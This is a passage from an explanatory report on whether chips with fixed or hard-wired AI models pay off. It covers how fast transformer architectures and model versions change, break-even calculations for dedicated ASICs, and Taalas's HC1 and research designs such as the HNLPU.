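| Transformers | – | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns are not fully comparable, because some cover training and others cover inference (running a finished model). Even so, transformers went from none of the work to a large share of it. Large language models alone made up 31% of the training in October 2022, two years after the paper on GPT-3, an early large language model.

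The basic transformer has changed much less since then. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* describes models from 2024 and 2025 as structurally similar to GPT-2, from 2019. Developers had replaced GPT-2's method for marking each word's position, its standard form of attention, and a simple function it applied between matrix multiplications. A chip could handle all three changes if it had fast matrix units and some programmable circuits, but not if it had every step of GPT-2 in fixed circuits.

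### What keeps changing

Attention is the step in which a transformer computes which earlier tokens matter for the next one. In its original form, it compares each token with every earlier token and stores data about all of them in the KV cache. Developers have found many ways to reduce this computation and storage. Grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention (MLA) store less data per token. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens, often 2,048. Kimi Delta Attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary.

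Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, catalogs open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Several series changed their attention layers during 2026.

| Series | Earlier design | Later designs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | June: sparse attention in all 78 layers | August: Kimi Delta Attention in 34 of 45 layers. November: 78 layers, of which 28 run twice |
| Kimi | June: MLA in all 61 layers | July: Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of 93 layers, MLA in the other 24. November: sparse attention in those 24 |
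| Tencent Hy | April: grouped-query attention in all 80 layers | August: sparse attention in all 78 layers |
| MiniMax | June: sparse attention in 57 of 60 layers | October: sparse attention in all 60 layers |

Kimi's developer built the November version from the July model instead of training a new one from scratch. It converted 24 layers during further training, so the design changed in about 14 weeks.

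Models that combine attention with other kinds of layers, known as hybrids, have also spread. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* traces the current interest to December 2023, when two models that used less attention, Mamba and Striped Hyena, attracted wide notice. By early 2026, Qwen 3.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 were all hybrids. Hybrids took about two years to go from research to wide use, roughly as long as an AI chip takes to go from design to deployment.

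Another change, the move to mixture-of-experts models, affects how much memory bandwidth a chip needs. In these models, many layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. Every model with more than 100 billion weights that Raschka lists from April to November 2026 works this way. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses 104 billion of them, or 3.7%, for each token. In 2024, Etched advertised its Sohu chip with a Llama model that uses all 70 billion of its weights for every token.

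When a chip serves many users, it still has to read nearly all of the experts, but it does far less arithmetic with each one. In the previous section's example, a GPU running a 70-billion-weight model reached its arithmetic limit at 281 users. With a model of Kimi K3's proportions, a chip with the same ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth would need about 27 times as many users, or 7,600, to reach that limit. If a designer had added arithmetic units for models like Llama, much of the extra speed would have gone unused on the models that followed.

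New attention designs have partly offset this by shrinking the KV cache. Tencent's April model stores 320 KiB for each token of a conversation, and its August model stores 93 KiB, even though the newer model has 2.6 times as many weights. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache shrinks from about 33 gigabytes to 9.5.

Number formats have also changed, and not always toward fewer bits. Google's first TPU used 8-bit and 16-bit integers. Xie, Davidson and colleagues report in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing* that the next two generations used bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format. Google's Ironwood chip is rated for 8-bit floating-point numbers, and Nvidia's test chip for transformers used 4-bit numbers. A chip with multipliers for only one of these formats would have missed part of the later gains.

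Some new models reuse an existing design. Raschka's catalog includes a German-English model from July that uses the Nemotron 3 Nano design unchanged, and a 33-billion-weight model from October with a plain stack of Llama-style layers. Owners of a chip built for either design could have kept using it by loading the new weights. But attention layers have changed most often in the largest models, which need the most computation.

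### How long a model stays in use

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how quickly customers move to newer models. They collected weekly data from February 2024 to October 2026 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. They treated each set of trained weights as a separate product and followed 62 versions that were among the most capable when they appeared.

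Four weeks after its first use, the typical model version had finished its initial growth. Twelve weeks later, it had lost half of its share of customers' spending, and after a year it had about 4% left. Developers usually announced a version's retirement after 11 months and stopped serving it after 16. Prices rarely changed, so customers were leaving for better models rather than cheaper, similar ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had more than 80% of paid revenue on the platform in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

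How quickly a leading model version loses share varies greatly by task. In programming, which accounts for half of the classified use, its share halves in nine weeks. In role-play, halving takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't fall at all. A chip that runs one fixed model would therefore be a safer investment for translation than for programming.

For a chip's owner, however, the amount of work matters more than market share. Zhang and colleagues found that versions still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start, because the market grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year. Chips dedicated to those versions could have stayed busy. This result is fragile because OpenRouter grew faster than the largest AI developers did. If a version's market had grown only as fast as those developers' revenue, the version's revenue would have fallen by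 67% to 78%.

OpenRouter's customers can also switch models by changing one line of text, so they probably switch faster than large companies that have tested their systems with a particular model. Consumer chatbots may change models at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers, because developers usually make a new model the default on the day they release it.

Customers stay with developers longer than with individual models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35% of the top ten models by customer spending on OpenRouter were still in the top ten after 12 weeks, compared with 80% for developers. A successful developer can therefore expect steady demand for a chip that runs all of its models, but not for one that runs only its current model.

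### How Google planned for change

Google's engineers expected models to change and designed their TPU chips to allow for it. One recommendation model, DLRM0, went through 43 versions between 2017 and 2022, or about one every six weeks, and its weights grew 4.2-fold. It ran on all five TPU products of that period.

This worked partly because Google recompiles its models for each new chip, which means translating them into that chip's instructions. Its engineers can then change the hardware without making existing models unusable. If every new chip had to run the old instructions, designers would have to keep the old circuits or imitate them. In a 2021 paper on the lessons of three TPU generations, Google's engineers conclude that "compiler compatibility trumps binary compatibility" (abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *Evolution of Google's TPUv4i*).

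The engineers also limited how much silicon they devoted to any one kind of model. Recommendation models look up entries in huge tables, which matrix units do poorly, so Google added small processors called SparseCores. These make recommendation models five to seven times as fast but use only about 5% of the chip's area and power, so Google would have wasted little if such models had disappeared.

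Jouppi and colleagues give recurrent networks, which made up 29% of the TPU workload in 2016, as an example of what could have gone wrong. Special circuits for these networks might have seemed worthwhile then, but would have been of little use once transformers replaced them. The design of the fourth-generation TPU began two years before the GPT-3 paper, yet the chip was well suited to the large language models that became popular after Google deployed it. The engineers put the stable, heavy work in fixed circuits and left the rest to software, as in Google's video chip.

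### When a dedicated chip pays for its design

The two-for-two rule for ASICs, which Magaki and colleagues proposed in 2016, is one case of a more general calculation. Let *B* be the yearly cost of doing a computation on existing hardware, *g* the factor by which an ASIC would reduce that cost, and *L* the number of years the ASIC stays useful. The ASIC saves *B*(1 − 1/*g*) a year, so it pays for its design if:

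*L* × *B* × (1 − 1/*g*) > NRE

The rule assumes that the design must pay for itself in one year. If *r* is the yearly cost divided by the NRE, the design needs a gain of at least *r*/(*r* − 1) to break even in that time. This formula reproduces the break-even chart in *ASIC Clouds*. For a useful life of *L* years, *rL* replaces *r*.

| Yearly cost ÷ NRE | Gain needed, one-year life | Gain needed, four-year life |
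|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | 2× |
| 1 | impossible | 1.33× |
| 1.5 | 3× | 1.2× |
| 2 | 2× | 1.14× |
| 5 | 1.25× | 1.05× |
| 10 | 1.11× | 1.03× |

The results below show how large the yearly bill must be to recover the cost of a leading-edge design. They are cautious because they use the highest estimate mentioned earlier, IBS's $725 million.

| ASIC's cost advantage | One-year life | Four-year life |
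|---|---|---|
| 1.25× | $3.6 billion | $906 million |
| 2× | $1.45 billion | $363 million |
| 5× | $906 million | $227 million |
| 1,000× | $726 million | $181 million |

As with mining chips, a longer useful life matters more than a larger cost advantage. Increasing the advantage from fivefold to 1,000-fold, as large as Bitcoin's gain, would reduce the bill needed to justify the chip by only 20%.

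The cost advantage also depends on how long the hardware stays useful. In the previous section's example, a GPU cost $40,000 to buy and $10,000 to power, while an equally fast dedicated chip cost $10,000 to make and $8,000 to power. Suppose both can run for four years, but the dedicated chip's only model goes out of use after one. The GPU can run the next model, so its yearly cost stays the same.

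| Hardware | Cost per year, four years of use | Cost per year, one year of use |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Dedicated chip made at cost | $4,500 | $12,000 |
| Dedicated chip at the GPU's price | $12,000 | $42,000 |

If the company uses each chip for four years, it saves $32,000 per chip and can recover $725 million with about 23,000 chips, but with one year of use it saves only $500 per chip and would need 1.45 million. So a short life is costly even for a company that can easily afford the design.

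Companies can reduce the NRE by choosing an older process. In early 2017, a set of masks cost $65,000 at 250 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm, according to Xie and colleagues. They point out that a lower NRE also lets a company replace its chips more often as software changes. But an older process works best when the gain from specialization is very large, as it was for the first Bitcoin ASICs. If each generation saves 30% of the power, an AI chip that is only 1.25 times as efficient as a GPU on the same process would lose its advantage if it were one generation behind.

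### Allowing for the chance of a change

Nobody knows in advance how long an algorithm will last. Suppose that a chip can run for four years, but each year there is a chance *p* that its algorithm goes out of use before the next year starts. The expected useful life in years is then:

1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)³

The algorithm also has to stay in use while engineers design and build the chip. If that takes two years, the expected life must also be multiplied by (1 − *p*)². The next table shows the yearly bill needed to recover $725 million, on average, with a twofold cost advantage. A short life would also reduce the cost advantage, as in the example above, but the table leaves this out.

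| Yearly chance of a change | Expected life once deployed | Bill needed if the chip is ready at once | Bill needed if it takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 years | $363 million | $363 million |
| 10% | 3.4 years | $422 million | $521 million |
| 25% | 2.7 years | $530 million | $943 million |
| 50% | 1.9 years | $773 million | $3.1 billion |
| 90% | 1.1 years | $1.3 billion | $131 billion |

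Even a 50% yearly chance that the algorithm changes would only about double the required bill if the chip were ready immediately. The two-year wait then multiplies that bill by four, because the algorithm has only a one-in-four chance of still being in use when the chip arrives. The last row roughly describes a chip for a single leading model, and the wait makes that project hopeless. In practice the company would lose somewhat less, because it could cancel the design as soon as the algorithm changed.

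These are averages, so a project that breaks even on average can still lose a lot of money. If the chance of a change is 50%, the chip is ready immediately and the bill is $773 million, the company has a 50% chance of getting only one year of use. It would then save $387 million, which is $338 million less than the chip cost to design.

### How fast the competition improves

The calculations so far assume that the existing hardware never gets better. Thompson and Spanuth drop this assumption. In their model, a customer can buy one specialized chip or spend the same money on a series of general-purpose chips, each faster than the one before. The specialized chip is the better choice if it does more work in total over the years that the money would last. The speed-up it needs is:

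speed-up = (*e*<sup>*rT*</sup> − 1)/(*rT*), where *r* = ln(1 + yearly improvement of general-purpose chips)

*T* is the number of years of general-purpose chips that the price of one specialized chip would buy. It depends on how many specialized chips share the design cost:

*T* = (*m*/2) × (1 + NRE/(*κN*))

Here *m* is the number of years between replacements, *κ* is the cost of manufacturing one chip, and *N* is the number of specialized chips made. The formula assumes that design and other fixed costs make up half the cost of a general-purpose chip. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a manufacturer would have to make if the NRE were $30 million, each chip cost $50 to manufacture, and chips were replaced every four years.

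| Speed-up from specialization | General-purpose chips improve 48% a year (2000–2004) | General-purpose chips improve 8% a year (2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10× | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2× | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

When CPUs were improving quickly, a customer who waited a few years could get the same speed-up without a specialized chip. As progress slowed, specialized chips became worthwhile for much smaller markets. The market must be larger if software has to be rewritten for the new chip. Thompson and Spanuth assume rewriting costs $11 per line, which adds about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines.

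A weakness of the model for AI is that it assumes the specialized chip stays useful for all of *T*, which is almost 17 years with 81,000 chips. If the algorithm lasted only four years, the same chip would need a speed-up of about five instead of two.

AI chips cost far more to make, so design is a smaller share of the total cost and *T* is shorter. With a design cost (NRE) of $725 million and a manufacturing cost of $10,000 per chip, the model gives a *T* of 2.1 to 3.5 years and the following speed-ups.

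| Dedicated chips made | GPUs improve 8% a year | GPUs improve 30% a year | GPUs improve 60% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1× | 1.6× | 2.5× |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1× | 1.3× | 1.7× |

The last column is closest to recent history. Peak speed per GPU rose about a thousandfold in ten years, by Dally's figures. The price of a data-center GPU rose from about $3,300 to around $30,000 over the same period, so speed per dollar improved by about 60% a year. Much of this came from smaller number formats and matrix units, so the pace may not continue. If it does, a chip that gains only 1.25 to 1.5 times by removing instruction overhead won't be worth designing, even for an order of a million chips. A chip with a fivefold gain would be worth designing for an order of 100,000. The requirement is lower for a company that makes its own chips, because it avoids a supplier's profit, while the model applies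 the same markup to both kinds of chip.

### Does rapid change rule out fixed chips?

The largest companies now spend enough that design cost alone no longer rules out a fixed AI chip, despite the common objection that models change too fast for anyone to recover that cost. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The hardest case in the break-even table, a chip with a 1.25-fold cost advantage and a one-year life, needs a yearly bill of $3.6 billion to break even, or about 0.5% of that total. Demand is also concentrated in a few models. In a typical week, ten model versions account for 88% of paid revenue on OpenRouter, so a single version could create enough work for its own chip.

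The stronger objection is that the chip may arrive too late. Jouppi and colleagues put the time to design, build and deploy a new AI supercomputer at two years or more. A two-year chip project that started on the day of a model's release would finish about eight months after developers typically stop serving the model. Google's first TPU took only 15 months, but even at that speed the chip would be in use for only about one month. A developer can start earlier if the chip depends only on the model's general design, which engineers choose before training. Work on a chip with the weights built in can't start as early, because the weights aren't final until training ends.

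AI tools could shorten the design stage by writing and checking circuit descriptions or arranging the circuits on the chip. If they cut the total time from two years to one, the bill needed at a 50% yearly chance of change would fall from $3.1 billion to $1.5 billion. They would help less with the later stages, because a factory still needs months to process advanced wafers, and engineers then have to test and install the chips. Makers of chips with a built-in model try to shorten these stages by changing only a few masks for each new model.

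Even if AI tools made the engineering free, a set of 3 nm masks would still cost close to $40 million. To pay for the masks alone, a chip with a twofold cost advantage and a one-year life would need a user with a yearly computing bill of $80 million. That is a small bill for a large AI company but too much for most other users.

AI models also change less abruptly than Monero's mining algorithm, whose changes disabled its ASICs, because nobody forces customers to stop using an old model. A company that runs its own translation or document-sorting system could keep an open-weight model for years if it worked well enough. It would mainly miss out on improvements, and that loss seems small for translation, where OpenRouter's customers have not abandoned older versions.

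### Could hardware slow the change?

The calculations above treat changes in AI models as something chipmakers can't influence. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that research ideas have often succeeded partly because they suited the available hardware and software, whether or not they were better than the alternatives. Hooker warns that specialized chips make it harder to pursue ideas that don't fit them.

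Neural networks themselves are an example. Thompson and Spanuth recount that researchers largely lost interest in them after the mid-1990s because computers were too slow. The neural network AlexNet ran on GPUs, whose parallel circuits suited its calculations. In 2012 it won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best program. Every later winner also used neural networks.

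The move from recurrent networks to transformers also fits the argument. A recurrent network must process text in order, which leaves much of a parallel chip idle. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, so developers could train it on far more data with the same chips. The change made special circuits for recurrent networks pointless, but it made matrix units more valuable. Existing hardware may therefore influence which new designs succeed more than it prevents change. Many of the recent attention designs, for example, reduce the memory traffic that limits current chips.

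*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's warning to transformers. If chipmakers optimize hardware for transformers, researchers may neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps instead of writing one token at a time. That would hurt research but keep transformer chips useful to their owners for longer.

Researchers can influence hardware as well. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build them. Google already uses machine learning to adjust its models and the layout of its TPU supercomputers to each other.

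The hardware lottery hypothesis is hard to test because nobody can observe which algorithms would have succeeded on chips that don't exist. But the spread of hybrids shows that a decade of matrix-focused chips has not stopped layer designs from changing. Most researchers write software for GPUs or TPUs, so new designs tend to run well on those chips. A startup with a few thousand fixed chips has no such influence on model design unless a major developer agrees to build its models around them.

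## What have chips with one AI model built into the silicon achieved?

A hard-wired model is an AI model whose trained weights are built into a chip's circuits. The chip never has to fetch the weights from external memory, but it can run only that model. The Canadian startup Taalas has made one such chip, the HC1, which generates about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, 29 times as many as an Nvidia B200 GPU. But when the GPU serves hundreds of users at once, it probably produces more tokens in total than the HC1 and uses only about 1.2 to 2.4 times as much energy per token. Researchers have predicted thousandfold gains for larger hard-wired models, but these predictions come from simulations and use a slow GPU as the baseline.

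### How a weight becomes part of a circuit

One way to build a model into a chip uses read-only memory (ROM), whose contents are fixed during manufacturing. *TOM* (2026), a proposal for a ROM-based AI chip, explains that ROM needs only one transistor per bit, while SRAM, the rewritable memory used in processor caches, needs six.

If the weights have only a few possible values, the ROM can also do much of the arithmetic. *Ankhdjet* (Pai, 2026) uses models whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1. Each weight is one transistor, which the factory connects to a "plus" wire, a "minus" wire or neither. The chip then adds the input, subtracts it or skips it, so it needs no multiplier.

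Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, build 4-bit weights into the wiring instead. They designed a system called the HNLPU for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss 120B. A typical output in this model is the sum of 2,880 inputs, each multiplied by a weight. But a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so many inputs share the same weight *a*, and the chip can add them before multiplying:

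*ax*<sub>1</sub> + *ax*<sub>2</sub> + *ax*<sub>3</sub> = *a*(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>)

Wires carry all the inputs with the same weight to one region of the chip, which adds them up and multiplies the total by that weight once. This replaces 2,880 multiplications with 16.

Taalas keeps its method secret. Its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication. Pai, who studied the company's patent filing, instead describes a one-transistor ROM that passes its bits to separate multiplication circuits.

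### What the chip still has to store

A chip with built-in weights still needs writable memory for the context of a conversation, the KV cache, because that context doesn't exist until a user starts typing. The chip has to read the cache for every new token, and *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) points out that fixing the weights doesn't reduce that work. The HC1 keeps its KV cache in SRAM on the same chip.

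In the HNLPU, the circuits that hold the weights take up 69% of each chip's area but draw only 25% of its power. The rest of the power goes to storing and processing the context, communicating with other chips, and connecting to external memory. Even if the weight circuits drew no power, the chip's total would fall by only a quarter.

Space for the context is also limited. The HNLPU's 16 chips have a total of 5.1 gigabytes of fast memory for it, and each token adds 36,864 numbers. If each number takes one byte and every layer stores the whole conversation, the memory holds about 139,000 tokens, or 640 for each of the 216 conversations the system can run at once. The overflow from longer conversations is stored in external memory, so the chips again have to wait for slow reads.

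### How much silicon a model needs

The HC1 holds 8 billion weights on 815 mm², close to the largest chip a factory can print in one exposure. That is about 102 mm² per billion weights. At the same density, a model with 800 billion weights would need 100 chips with a total area of 81,500 mm², which is more than the area of a whole 300 mm wafer (about 70,700 mm²).

The table compares this estimate with three others. It assumes that Taalas's planned second-generation chip, the HC2, is the same size as the HC1.

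| Method | Area for 8 billion weights | Area for 800 billion weights | HC1-sized chips for 800 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate multiplier for each weight, 5 nm | 11,700 mm² | 1,170,000 mm² | 1,440 |
| HNLPU, 5 nm | 880 mm² | 88,200 mm² | 108 |
| HC1, 6 nm | 815 mm² | 81,500 mm² | 100 |
| HC2, at the planned 20 billion weights per chip | 326 mm² | 32,600 mm² | 40 |

The first row is based on Liu and colleagues' estimate for the most obvious design and counts only the multipliers. Earlier ROM designs needed even more area. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts it at more than 100,000 mm² for a model with 7 billion weights. The HNLPU and the HC1 need almost the same area per weight, even though they seem to store the weights in different ways.

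Storing each weight in fewer bits saves space. For example, *TOM* fits 7 billion weights, each −1, 0 or +1, into 1.75 gigabytes. But the number of weights in the largest models is growing much faster than the number of bits per weight is falling. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need 350 chips at the HC1's density or 140 at the HC2's. It uses only 3.7% of its weights for each token, so most of that expensive silicon would be idle at any moment. A GPU keeps the unused weights in cheaper memory chips.

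### Taalas's HC1

Taalas unveiled the HC1 in February 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The table combines figures from Taalas' product page, The Next Platform's interview with the founders, and the company's announcement, Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI*.

| Property | HC1 |
|---|---|
| Speed for one user | about 17,000 tokens per second |
| Power | about 200 W per card, or 2,500 W for a server with ten cards |
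| Chip | 815 mm², 53 billion transistors |
| Process | TSMC 6 nm |
| Number format | a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights |
| Accuracy | somewhat lower than on GPUs; the announcement gives no scores |
| Time to produce a chip for a new model | two months, according to the company |

The company had a team of 24 and had spent $30 million by then. That is far below the $725 million IBS estimated for a large 2 nm chip, although the HC1 uses a much older process.

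Taalas measured 16,960 tokens per second on the HC1 and 594 on Nvidia's B200, according to ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200*. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* reports that the company claimed a 73-fold advantage over the older H200 at a tenth of the power. Programmable chips that also specialize in fast replies come closer to the HC1's speed. Cerebras reaches about 2,000 tokens per second per user on the same model and Groq about 600, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*.

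Taalas measured the HC1's speed itself, at about 17,000 tokens per second, and CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) repeats that figure. Anyone can try the chip through a public chatbot, but The Next Platform was still waiting for independent tests when the HC1 launched. The figures for power and cost also come only from Taalas.

### Speed for one user and total throughput

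A GPU that serves 500 users at once can generate 500 tokens each time it reads the model's weights, instead of one. The B200's 594 tokens per second is therefore a fair baseline for how quickly one person gets a reply, but not for total throughput, energy per token or cost per token.

By a rough calculation, a B200 serving Llama 3.1 8B to 500 users could produce up to 70,000 tokens per second. The model adds 65,536 numbers to the KV cache for each token. Taalas used prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each, so a conversation averages about 1,500 tokens while the model is answering. At one byte per number, that comes to 98 megabytes per user. For 500 users, the B200 would have to read 49 gigabytes of context and 8 gigabytes of weights at each step, which takes 7.1 milliseconds at 8 terabytes per second. Real software doesn't reach the memory's full speed and also has to process the prompts,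 so the lower end of each range in the table is half the calculated rate.

| | HC1 | B200, one user | B200, 500 users (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for each user | 16,960 | 594 | 70–140 |
| Total tokens per second | 16,960 | 594 | 35,000–70,000 |
| Power | 200 W | up to 1,000 W | up to 1,000 W |
| Energy per token | 0.012 J | up to 1.7 J | 0.014–0.029 J |

The HC1 is up to 140 times as energy-efficient as a GPU serving one user, but only 1.2 to 2.4 times as efficient as a GPU serving 500, which also produces two to four times as many tokens in total as the HC1. The advantage shrinks because the GPU's users share the energy used to read weights from memory. By Dally's figures, reading a one-byte weight from a separate memory chip takes 160 pJ, about 100 times the HC1's total energy per weight, but sharing the read among 500 users reduces this to 0.3 pJ each.

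The HC1 might do better than the table suggests. Taalas publishes the chip's speed per user but not its total throughput, and the table assumes the two are the same. If each layer has its own circuits, the chip could process several users' tokens at once, each in a different layer, as long as its SRAM had room for all their conversations. The GPU also has the advantage of a newer 4 nm process.

Taalas says its hardware costs 20 times less to build than the fastest alternative, but it hasn't published a price, so nobody outside the company can yet compare its cost per token with that of other chips. The fastest alternative is built for fast replies, and the saving could be much smaller compared with a GPU that serves hundreds of users.

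Fast replies can still be valuable. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) report in *ultra high interactivity on nvidia* that users pay extra for "fast modes" and that speed matters most in applications such as live voice conversations. A programmer waiting for an AI agent to finish a long task might also pay more per token to get the result sooner.

### Where the HC1's speed comes from

The 29-fold speed advantage over the B200 has three parts. A B200 reading 16-bit weights could not exceed about 500 tokens per second, so Taalas probably tested it with 8-bit weights, which would allow up to 1,000.

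| Source of the advantage | Factor |
|---|---|
| The GPU ran below its memory limit | 1.7 |
| The HC1's weights have 3 to 6 bits instead of 8 | 1.3–2.7 |
| The HC1 does not read weights from external memory | 6–13 |

Avoiding memory reads is thus the largest factor, but lower precision also contributes, and it reduces accuracy somewhat. The model's small size raises the HC1's absolute speed but probably not its lead over GPUs, which also run small models faster. The small size does make a single-chip product possible.

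A chip can avoid external memory without having the model hard-wired. Cerebras keeps the weights in 44 gigabytes of rewritable memory on a chip the size of a dinner plate. In 2024 it ran the same Llama model at about 1,800 tokens per second (Willison 2024, *28th August 2024*), using 16-bit numbers throughout, according to TechPowerUp. The HC1 is about eight times as fast with a 57th of the silicon, and it stores roughly four to eight times as many bits of weights per square millimeter. Much of the benefit of hard-wiring over other on-chip memory is therefore that the model fits in less silicon.

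*Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a superconducting chip design. Making its weights programmable would take 6.8 to 11 times as much logic, plus memory for the weights. But the chip would load the weights only once per model, so it would not need any more external data while running.

### Designs that exist only on paper

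Liu and colleagues report much larger gains for the HNLPU than Taalas does for the HC1. Their 16 chips would generate 249,960 tokens per second, 5,555 times as many as an Nvidia H100, and 1,047 times as many tokens per joule. They laid out the main circuits and simulated the system but did not have the chips made.

Most of the size of these ratios comes from the GPU baseline. The H100 in their test generated only 45 tokens per second, while the HNLPU's figure is the total for up to 216 conversations at once. Each conversation would get about 1,160 tokens per second, 26 times the GPU's speed. Even for a single user, 45 tokens per second is very slow for an H100. GPT-oss 120B uses about 5 billion weights per token, or 2.5 gigabytes at four bits each, and the H100 reads memory fast enough to allow roughly 1,300 tokens per second.

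Etched's 2024 announcement implied that an H100 serving many users could process about 3,100 tokens per second on a Llama model that uses 14 times as many weights per token as GPT-oss. If an H100 ran GPT-oss at the same speed, the HNLPU's energy advantage would fall from 1,047-fold to about 15-fold, and its throughput per chip would be only five times the H100's.

The cost estimate has the same problem. In a 2026 revision, Liu and colleagues estimate that the HNLPU would be 41.7 to 80.4 times as cost-effective as H100s, even if its weights were updated every year. The original version compared eight HNLPU systems with 10,000 GPUs that each generated 45 tokens per second. If the revision assumes the same GPU speed, the advantage disappears once each GPU generates 1,900 to 3,600 tokens per second.

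Programmable chips may already match the HNLPU's simulated speed for one user. SemiAnalysis saw OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which can run many models, produce about 1,400 tokens per second per user on a GPT-oss model.

Other research designs are smaller or less complete.

| Design | What it would run | Process | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| HNLPU | GPT-oss 120B | 5 nm | layout and simulation |
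| *TOM* | models with weights of −1, 0 and +1 | 7 nm | simulation |
| *BitROM* | models with weights of −1, 0 and +1 | 65 nm | layout and simulation |
| *Ankhdjet* | small test circuits | 130 nm | submitted to a factory, with chips expected in 2027 |

Pai's open-source program turns a published model into a chip layout. Its energy figures come from simulation, and Pai claims no advantage over existing chips. Pai also found that *BitROM*'s method of storing two weights in each transistor would not be economical at 130 nm.

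Fixing the weights can also make a circuit larger. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) reports an FPGA experiment with two versions of a tiny network of 16,384 weights. The hard-wired version needed 15 times as much logic as the ordinary one and did not fit on the FPGA. A hard-wired design needs a separate circuit for each weight, while an ordinary design can reuse one multiplier for many weights. Hard-wiring saves space only if each weight's circuit is tiny, as in a ROM, or if the alternative also has a separate circuit for every weight, as in the superconducting design.

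### What an owner can still change

HC1 users can adjust the context length and add low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of trainable weights that modify a model's output. An adapter consists of two narrow matrices whose product acts as a correction to the original weights, which stay fixed. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. The adapter fits in the chip's SRAM, so developers can adapt the model to a task or style without making a new chip. *ROMA* (2025) proposes the same division, with the base model in ROM and the adapters and context in SRAM. The HNLPU can't use adapters yet, but Liu and colleagues list them as future work.

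ServeTheHome's *AMD to Acquire Taalas for Model-Specific AI Inference Chips* notes that the owner has to replace the chips to run a different model. Taalas limits the cost of making chips for a new model by changing only two metal layers. A company executive told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as getting customized chips for it. But when a larger model is split across several chips, each chip holds different weights and needs its own version of those two layers. An 800-billion-weight model on 100 chips the size of Taalas's HC1 would therefore need 200 custom masks.

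The HNLPU has the same problem. Ten of its 70 mask layers differ from chip to chip, and the revised estimate of its design cost is $59 million to $124 million. Giving every weight its own multiplier would have required masks costing more than $6 billion.

If Taalas can deliver a chip two months after receiving a model, it would avoid most of the two-year wait that makes fixed chips risky. The company has not yet shown publicly that it can do this. Its HC1 chip appeared 19 months after the model built into it, although Taalas was also developing the technology during that time. Taalas planned to have a second, mid-sized model in its labs in spring 2026 and a leading model on HC2 chips the following winter.

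In August 2026, AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to buy Taalas for an undisclosed sum. AMD (2026) plans to combine the technology with its own GPUs in complete systems, but it named no customers for hard-wired chips in its announcement. In mid-October the companies still expected to complete the deal by the end of the year, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026).
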